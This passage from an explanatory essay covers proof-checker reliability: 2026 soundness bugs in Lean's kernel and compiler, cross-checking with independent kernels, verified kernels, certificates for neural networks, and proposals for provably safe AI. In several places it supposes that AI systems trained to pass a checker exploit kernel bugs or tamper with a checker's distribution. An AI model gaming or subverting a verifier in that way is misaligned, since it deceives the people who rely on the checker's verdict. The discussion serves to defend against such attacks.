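The faulty test for propositions was more worrying, because nanoda shared it. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must prevent authors from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could extract 1 from one proof that a number exists and 2 from another, and conclude that 1 = 2. The kernel therefore tests whether something is a proof before allowing data to be extracted from it. If the kernel could not finish simplifying an expression, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and the protection did not apply. Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) report that nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.

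The other two errors were in code that the kernel relies on, not in its logic. Lean's runtime counts how many places in a program use each object so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion uses. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data. The second error involved GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Some official Lean releases contained an old version with known errors. Lean's developers also limited the numbers that the kernel computes to 128 megabytes, enough for about 300 million digits.

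According to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026), all three of Selsam's August discoveries require deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten a project that only compiles its own ordinary code. This is reassuring for Mathlib, whose contributors mostly want to know whether their theorems are true, but less so for someone who receives a proof from an AI system trained to get proofs past a checker. In Xena, Buzzard considers it too pessimistic to say that Lean verification means little because Lean's kernel may contain other bugs and AI systems will exploit them, just as it would be too optimistic to accept every result that comes with Lean code.

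### Errors that enter through the compiler

Lean can also accept a proof of a false statement when its kernel has no errors. Many Lean functions have both a logical definition, which the kernel can evaluate, and faster code, which the compiler uses. When an author uses the compiled code for a calculation in a proof, Lean adds the result as an axiom. If the compiled code disagrees with the logical definition, that axiom can be false.

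Trail of Bits used such a disagreement for its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers were testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6 when they found a function that extracts part of a text. For certain positions far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. Any theorem follows from that contradiction. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours of the report, and the disagreement itself five days later.

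A second kernel would not help here, because it would accept the same axiom. A reader can instead check the list of axioms behind the theorem, which contains one more than the usual three. The extra axiom's name shows that it came from the compiler. The risk is harder to avoid in results that rely mostly on the compiler, such as Szeider's van der Waerden theorem. A reader can tell from the extra axioms that the result depends on the compiler, but not whether the compiler made a mistake.

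Errors in the runtime can also affect ordinary Lean programs. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described one that tests of lean-zip, a file-compression library written in Lean, had exposed. When a program asked to read an extremely large amount of data from a file, the runtime reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. A proof about lean-zip's source code would not have ruled out this error, because the error was in the runtime.

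### Two checkers and a prover that chooses its proof

Running a second checker would greatly reduce the risk of wrongly accepting a file if errors in separately written programs were unrelated and files arrived at random. Under those assumptions, two checkers that each wrongly accepted one file in a million would both wrongly accept only one in a trillion.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the first assumption by having 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and 6 never failed. If the failures had been independent, roughly 130 inputs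 would have caused two or more programs to fail. The actual number was 1,255, and 2 inputs caused 8 programs to fail. The students tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs even though they had worked separately.

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, so their experiment did not test the second assumption. Someone who wants to deceive two checkers chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one false proof that both accept. However rare such proofs are, an AI system might find one by studying the two programs. The proof can exploit a different bug in each checker, as Kumar's false disproof did with Lean's kernel and nanoda.

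The second checker still makes an attack harder. Kumar's file needed two errors that fit together, and it failed against the current version of nanoda. Of the errors from July and August, Lean's kernel and the current nanoda are known to have shared only the faulty test for propositions. A second checker was much less useful when its code was not really independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same error with nested types as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types follows the official code closely. Two kernels that use the same version of GMP will also share any errors in its arithmetic.

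This suggests choosing checkers that differ from one another and updating them together. Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat proof on August 17, four days before Lean's developers fixed the error that their kernel shared with nanoda. Acceptance by those two kernels at that time is therefore weaker evidence than it would be today. The Riemann proof came three months later and passed five different kernels. There is no sign that either proof relies on a kernel error.

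Checking a proof with extra kernels does not reveal that the theorem's statement is misleading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by altering Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version measured the difference between the sum and the target with Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which gives 0 when the true answer would be negative. For the target 20, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution because 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upward. All six kernel checks on comparator's website accepted the proof.

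### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more kernels. In a June 2026 presentation, they argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that one kernel would miss (Lean, 2026). The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs anyone's kernel on a common set of tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, though several were variants of the same program. The entries were written in many languages, including Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL, assembly language and the typesetting language TeX.

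The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have a single right answer. Twenty-seven never accepted an invalid proof, although some declined to judge certain files or rejected valid proofs. The other nine accepted between one and six invalid proofs each.

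| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 63 seconds |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 96 seconds |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 9.6 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 16.0 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 17.0 minutes |
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 0 | 53.5 minutes |

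The times are for a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib. The Arena calculates them from processor instruction counts, which makes them comparable across machines but leaves out any gain from using several processors at once. The fastest kernel takes about a thirtieth as long as the official one, so running a second or even a fifth check on Mathlib adds little computing time.

The results also give a small test of whether the checkers' errors are independent. The nine unsound entries made 29 wrong acceptances, an average of 0.3 per invalid proof, but six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by its name, this test concerns nested inductive types, the feature that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Two pairs among the six each seem to be versions of one program, but that still leaves four separate projects with the same weakness. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment,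 the errors cluster where the task is difficult.

A perfect score in the Arena means only that a kernel handles the known attacks. The organizers added tests for the Collatz exploit only after Gopinathan had reported it, and an attacker would look for an attack that is not yet in the collection. One remedy is to prove that a kernel has no errors that an attacker could exploit.

### Kernels with proofs of correctness

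A verified kernel checks a proof assistant's proofs, much as a verified SAT checker checks a solver's, but it has to handle a far richer logic. Researchers had built several verified kernels before 2026, and the proofs of their correctness differ greatly in what they cover.

| Checker | What its developers have proved | What they assume or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Everything it accepts is true in its logic, down to the machine code | The proof assistant HOL4 and a description of the processor |
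| Candle, a copy of HOL Light | Every theorem it outputs is valid, down to the machine code | HOL4, a description of the processor and a strong enough set theory |
| MetaRocq | It accepts only what the rules of Rocq's core language allow | That computations in this language always finish; some features of Rocq |
| Isabelle proof checker | It accepts only proofs that follow Isabelle's basic rules | That the rules are consistent; the compiler |
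| lean4lean | Parts of Lean's type theory, with work still under way in October 2026 | Inductive types, as of August |
| con-leche | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory | That this set theory is consistent; Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | It follows con-leche's checking method | The same set theory; the Rust compiler |

Milawa, by Jared Davis, starts with a very simple checker and replaces it in stages with checkers that accept larger and larger steps. Before each new checker takes over, the old one must verify a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could also have proved. Davis and Magnus Myreen then used HOL4 to prove that the whole system is sound. Candle, which Kumar had worked on years before he published the false disproof, protects its theorems even from the programs that users run inside it. This rules out tricks like the one Adams used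 to make HOL Light accept "false".

Rocq and Lean are harder to verify because their kernels do more. MetaRocq has a verified checker for most of Rocq's core language, but early versions left out the module system and other features. In July 2026, Carneiro's proof for lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks someone trying to complete this part of the proof would have found the bug.

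AI systems have since sped up this work. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a new Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assigns a set to every type that the kernel accepts and shows that each accepted proof corresponds to a true statement about these sets. The false proposition corresponds to the empty set, so it can have no proof. The verified kernel is still fast and can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

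The proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the compiled program or the Lean runtime it runs on, so it cannot exclude errors like the overflowing memory counter. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same method. A false proof that exploits Lean's runtime is unlikely to work against Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both kernels is much safer than one that passes only con-leche.

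An AI system wrote con-leche's consistency proof, and the official Lean kernel checked it. If the official kernel has an undiscovered bug, the proof could in principle exploit it. The Arena reduces this risk by using an exported copy of the con-leche project as a test, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept that copy. People also have to read the statement of con-leche's consistency theorem.

### What no kernel can prove about itself

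These proofs would still rest on some assumptions even if every program and processor were perfect. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if someone proved in Lean, without any extra assumption, that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction, Lean would be inconsistent and its proofs would be worthless.

A consistency proof therefore has to start from something stronger than the system it is about. In 2006 Harrison gave two such proofs for HOL Light. The first uses ordinary HOL Light to prove the consistency of a weaker version, which lacks the axiom that an infinite collection exists. The second uses a stronger version, which has an added axiom about a much larger collection, to prove that ordinary HOL Light is consistent. Neither proof shows that the system in which it was carried out is consistent.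 Con-leche's proof likewise assumes the consistency of the set theory in which it builds its model.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent developers from proving in Lean that a program applies Lean's rules correctly, because this weaker result does not establish that the rules are consistent. The proof for the Isabelle checker is of this kind. It rules out programming mistakes, which caused all the kernel errors in the table for July and August.

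Most mathematicians already accept the remaining assumption in some form. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner, who translated ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back needs extra axioms stating that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in the rules of such a type theory would therefore also be a contradiction in this extended set theory. Nobody can prove that the extended theory has no contradiction, but mathematicians have studied such axioms for decades without finding one.

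### Simpler logics or more kernels

Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson says that gloating would be out of place, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and instead criticizes how much work Lean and similar systems give to the kernel. Hacker News commenters read the post as arguing that the systems that seem to need such large kernels are the ones that keep proofs as objects.

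Lean and Rocq build recursive functions and inductive types into the kernel so that it can do calculations itself. HOL Light and Isabelle handle inductive types outside the kernel. When a user defines a new type, a program builds a set of existing objects that has the required structure and proves that the set is not empty. The kernel then introduces a new type whose members correspond to those of the set. For a contradictory definition such as Bad, no suitable set exists, so the program fails. The kernel therefore doesn't need a special test for bad definitions, and a mistake in the program cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

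Two of the 2026 errors support Paulson on this point. The Collatz bug lay in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, and the faulty cache produced a false proof by corrupting an induction principle that the kernel had generated. HOL Light handles nested inductive types and generates induction principles outside its kernel. The errors in the memory counter and the old GMP library don't support him, because a small kernel can also fail on a faulty runtime. A simple logic doesn't guarantee consistency either. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle's rules for definitions allowed a contradiction, through an interaction between new types and constants with several meanings.

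Moving work out of the kernel makes checking slower, as Flyspeck's inequalities showed. Lean's users have also built a great deal on its existing logic, including 2.5 million lines in Mathlib. One Hacker News reader thinks AI has changed this tradeoff, because it makes formalization so fast that designers can use a simpler logic and add verified extensions where they need speed.

De Moura responds to the bugs by checking each proof with several kernels. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

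The two positions overlap. De Moura's team is also renovating the official kernel, and one of its contributors, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels whose specifications would be easier to validate. A simpler logic would help reduce the clustering of errors that Knight and Leveson found, because it has fewer difficult features for several programmers to get wrong. More kernels help catch errors in compilers, runtimes and arithmetic libraries, which no choice of logic can prevent. For Lean's existing proofs, only de Moura's approach is available now, and nanoda's record in July and August shows that it catches most errors.

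Relying on many kernels creates its own problems. One Hacker News reader is worried because Lean's online checking service picks up new versions of nanoda every day. An AI system looking for an easy way to get a proof accepted might tamper with the checker's distribution instead of searching for a logical error, and the reader expects such attempts to become much more common than soundness bugs.

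The other problem is size. A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, about four times as many as the Fermat proof, and some Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says the current method of exporting an entire project for each external check will not work at that scale. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format and on ways for external kernels to check only the parts that have changed.

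## 2017 to 2026: certificates about trained neural networks

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it, as they can about a circuit. The network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

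In a typical theorem, the output satisfies a stated bound for every input in a stated region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved such theorems about 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network reads five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One proof, which took just under eight hours of computing, showed that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Engineers had earlier tested collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests covers every point of a continuous region. For another property, Katz and colleagues found an input on which a network contradicted the table of instructions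 it was meant to replace.

### Why a certificate may have to be long

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. They proved the hardness part by turning a formula into a network. The clause "a or b" becomes a node that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which gives 0 if both inputs are 0 and 1 if either is 1. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − a in place of a. A final node adds up the results for all the clauses.

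Pollitt's small unsatisfiable formula has four clauses, and every assignment breaks exactly one of them, so the final node always gives 3. Proving that it never reaches 4 amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. With a = b = ½, all four clause nodes would give 1, so the construction needs extra nodes that force each input close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired some flaws in the original argument and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

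If a network violates a property, one bad input is a short certificate, which anyone can check by running the network. The claim that no bad input exists is a claim of unsatisfiability. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that short certificates for all such claims would imply NP = coNP, as they would for unsatisfiable formulas. This again concerns the worst case, and the networks people train in practice may be easier to certify.

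### A certificate worked by hand

For example, a network might have one node, z = ReLU(2x), with x at most 1. We can prove that z cannot reach 3 by assuming that it does and deriving a contradiction. The bend in ReLU's graph complicates this, but the graph is straight on either side of the bend, so the proof has a separate case for each side.

In the active case, 2x is at least zero and z equals 2x. The certificate gives a multiplier for each fact:

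| Fact | As a formula | Multiplier | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is at most 1 | x − 1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 2x − 2 ≤ 0 |
| The node is active | z − 2x = 0 | 1 | z − 2x = 0 |
| z reaches 3 | 3 − z ≤ 0 | 1 | 3 − z ≤ 0 |
| Sum | | | 1 ≤ 0 |

In the inactive case, z = 0. Adding this to 3 − z ≤ 0 gives 3 ≤ 0, which is also false. Both cases are impossible, so z never reaches 3.

The complete certificate is a tree with two branches and a list of multipliers at the end of each. The checker confirms that the branches cover both cases, that no inequality has a negative multiplier, and that each sum is a false statement containing only numbers. If the first multiplier were 1 instead of 2, the sum would be 2 − x ≤ 0, and the checker would reject the certificate because x remains.

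Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that with d variables, d + 1 nonzero multipliers are always enough. The active case above has two variables and uses three multipliers. The time needed to check them grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025).

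The main problem is the size of the tree. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues needed far fewer because they split on a node only when they had to. After they fixed about a tenth of the nodes, the resulting bounds often determined the rest. Even so, one property took 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and the verifier timed out on four other networks.

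### Proofs from the Marabou verifier

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore could not guarantee correct answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues addressed this by making a later verifier, Marabou, write a tree of cases with Farkas multipliers. Marabou already combined equations to derive tighter bounds on each variable. The new version also records which combination produced each bound, so the multipliers are available when two bounds contradict each other.

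Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested proof production in Marabou on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou answered "no violation" to 113 of them. The proof trees for these answers had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77, which affected 16 answers. An SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so the 16 answers were still correct. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving. The slowdown relative to Marabou at full speed may be larger, because the team had turned off some of its methods for tightening bounds, which could not yet produce proofs.

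Marabou's first checker was written in C++ and also used rounded arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and prover, and described it in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that any multipliers it accepts rule out a solution. They proved only parts of the whole program's correctness, for example that it handles the tree of cases properly. The new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but does not scale as well.

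A more recent verifier, PICID, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. The SAT solver tracks the cases and records its reasoning in LRAT, while Marabou picks the next node to split on and supplies the multipliers. PICID merges both into one proof in a standard SMT format. It also drops intermediate results that the final contradiction does not use, much as DRAT-trim skips unmarked clauses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that over 99% of its proofs passed an independent checker, which uses exact arithmetic but is not verified. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the proof showed which steps might have caused it.

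Marabou and PICID simplify the network and the property before they begin recording, so the proof concerns the simplified problem. Someone who receives such a certificate has to trust the simplification or repeat it with other software. In proof-carrying code, the host avoided this problem by computing the verification condition itself.

*TorchLean* (2026) takes the same approach in Lean. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and uses a small checker to check their certificates against a formal definition of the network.

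### What the best verifiers can handle

Most of the fastest verifiers do not supply proofs. Researchers compare them in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks ranging from about 100 parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
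|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The aircraft receives suitable instructions in a stated range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each color value by up to 1/255 does not change an image's label |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes do not change an image's label |
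| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changing some or all of the pixels slightly does not change an image's label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

Both tools rely on bound propagation, which calculates a range for each node from the ranges in the layer before it. This is fast, but the ranges can be wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. When the ranges are too wide to prove a property, the tools split the problem into cases. Splitting takes too long for large networks, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers then usually use sound methods that may fail to reach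 an answer.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes a network that labels 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays correct when each color value changes by up to 2/255. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, these figures fall to under 58% and about 35%.

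Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid violation. The organizers have no general way to detect a false claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a violation. The SAT Competition had the same problem before it required proofs, and Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a long-term goal. For now, the organizers use some problems with known answers, including 100 random formulas converted into networks by a construction like the one from 2017.

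Leading language models are far larger than anything in the contest. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16. The main American developers have generally not published the sizes of their strongest models since then. The vision transformers in the contest use the same basic design as language models, but the organizers' versions have only two or three layers.

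The variety of possible inputs is an obstacle, as well as the number of parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGGNet-16, yet *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies only how its individual early layers distribute their attention among the words of a text. VGGNet-16's properties concern small changes to one picture, while a useful claim about a language model would have to cover a huge variety of prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that only queries the model may have to try every prompt, and that a practical proof needs a set of prompts with a simple logical description.

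The safeNLP benchmark avoids this difficulty by verifying only a small filter. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One version of the filter recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the benchmark uses several rewordings and the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box.

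### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every step. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and programs add a node's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

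An exact checker catches rounding errors in the verifier, but the network itself still rounds when it runs. If a proof shows that an output never exceeds 2, the running network might still produce a number slightly above 2. This is harmless if only outputs of 3 or more are unsafe and someone has shown that the network's rounding errors total less than 1. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP, takes rounding into account when it runs on a CPU.

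Rounding also complicated the contest's rules. Earlier editions accepted a violation that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "violated" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly inside the region, and the organizers ran the network on a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use that result to penalize another tool that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule can settle such borderline cases independently of the software.

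### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier that splits cases uses no knowledge of how a network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests whether such knowledge can shorten a proof. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on accuracy, such as "the model is right on at least 90% of all inputs".

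The most direct proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but for four numbers between 0 and 63 it takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the model works. Put simply, the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to. A program can calculate how much attention could shift from each larger number to each smaller one, which means checking at most 64² = 4,096 pairs. It can then check whether the copying step still gives the right answer.

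The shorter proof usually certifies a lower accuracy than the model has, because it assumes the worst case for every pair at once, even if no single input combines them all. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models and found that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's inner workings by how short the resulting proof is and how tight its bound is.

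The main obstacle to larger models was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the differences look like noise. If 100 such differences each shift a result by 0.01, randomly up or down, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all 100 shifting the result the same way, which adds up to 1. These allowances grow with each step of the calculation until the bound is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

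They also could not shorten the part of the proof about the copying step by much. Their models had a single layer and lacked several components of ordinary language models. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every input.

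### Models that prove each answer

Another approach checks a proof of each answer instead of examining the network. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove its answers to a fixed verifier, a simple program that the developers choose before training. In general, the verifier may send the model random follow-up questions, in which case it may accept a wrong answer with a small probability.

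Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, for which the extended version of Euclid's algorithm supplies a certificate. For 252 and 198, the model has to output 18 together with the certificate, 4 and −5, which the verifier then checks. An ordinary small transformer almost always found the right divisor but gave no proof. Amit and colleagues then trained models in three ways:

- A model that imitated examples of accepted proofs convinced the verifier about 60% of the time.
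- Further training that rewarded the model when the verifier accepted its proof raised this to about 78%.
- A model whose examples also showed the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm reached about 96%.

The 96% is an average over random inputs, so it doesn't guarantee success on any particular one. The verifier's guarantee holds for every input and every model, because no pair of whole numbers can make a wrong divisor pass. A user who ignores unproved answers will never accept a wrong one, but will get no usable answer about 4% of the time.

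A Marabou certificate covers inputs that nobody has tried, so an engineer can rely on it before the aircraft takes off. But it applies to one set of weights, and any retraining makes it out of date. A program that checks a model's individual answers still works after retraining, and it works for models of any size. However, it needs a task whose correct answers have checkable proofs, and it can't be used to predict whether the model will find one. AI systems that write Lean proofs are checked in this second way. Lean's kernel can confirm a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by Claude without anyone knowing how Claude works, but this is no evidence about what Claude will do when asked for something else.

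## 2023 to 2026: proposals to require certificates for claims about dangerous AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that computers run a powerful AI program only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets society's safety rules. Others have since developed less demanding versions, and a British government agency has funded one. Critics reply that nobody knows how to express the most serious dangers as a theorem.

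### Computers that refuse unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems, including neural networks, discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets a formal specification.
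3. Under a global standard, powerful chips and operating systems run only programs whose proofs pass a check.

Neural networks would mostly not be used after the first step, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify. Either a language model would write the program directly, or a second AI system would study the network and extract its algorithm. AI systems could write the program and the proof but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specification. The checker can be very small; one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python.

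Physical devices would work the same way: secure hardware would confirm a condition before the device acts. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a hypothetical terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, chips, DNA synthesis machine and drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

They compare the policy to drug regulation, where a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a drug, except that hardware would enforce this rule automatically. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggested making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

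Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no weaker approach can guarantee safety. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so a safety property either has a proof or can fail, and a hostile AGI may find the failure. This is true, but the shortest proof may be as long as a list of all the states, and even a device with 300 bits of memory has far too many to list. Unless NP = coNP, any given proof format will leave some safe systems without a reasonably short proof. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. Omohundro answers that engineers should design systems to be easy to verify, as they already simplify bridges and chips to make analysis easier.

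AI systems have become much better at the second step. In another talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) reported that they could write verified programs for 82% of test problems in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, but only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Less than a year later, Claude agents finished their Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Deciding what to prove now looks like a bigger obstacle than writing the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

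### A model of the world

A rule against harm concerns what happens after a program acts, so a proof about the program's output is not enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

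For example, the specification for a greenhouse might require its temperature to stay between 10 and 30°C, and in the world model the weather might change the temperature by at most 4 degrees a minute. Suppose the verifier proves that each minute, before the weather acts, an AI controller brings the temperature at least halfway back to 20°C. If the temperature starts within 10 degrees of 20°C, the controller reduces the gap to at most 5 degrees, and the weather can widen it to at most 9. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the temperature never leaves the permitted range.

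The certificate is short and covers unlimited time, but it depends on the figure of 4 degrees. If someone leaves the door open in winter and the temperature falls by 6 degrees in a minute, the gap can reach 11 degrees and the plants may die, even though the theorem is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors by bounding the probability that the world model is wrong at each step. If that probability is at most ε, a proof covering n steps guarantees that the specification holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the greenhouse, with one-minute steps and ε = 1/10,000, this lower bound is about 87% for one day and almost zero for a year.

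They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets |
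| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognize human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
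| 7 | – | Everything people might want in every situation |

This proposal is broader than Tegmark and Omohundro's, although both are among its 17 authors. It allows a neural network to stay in use. When nobody can find a proof, it also accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing. Above some level of risk, the developer would have to supply the guarantee.

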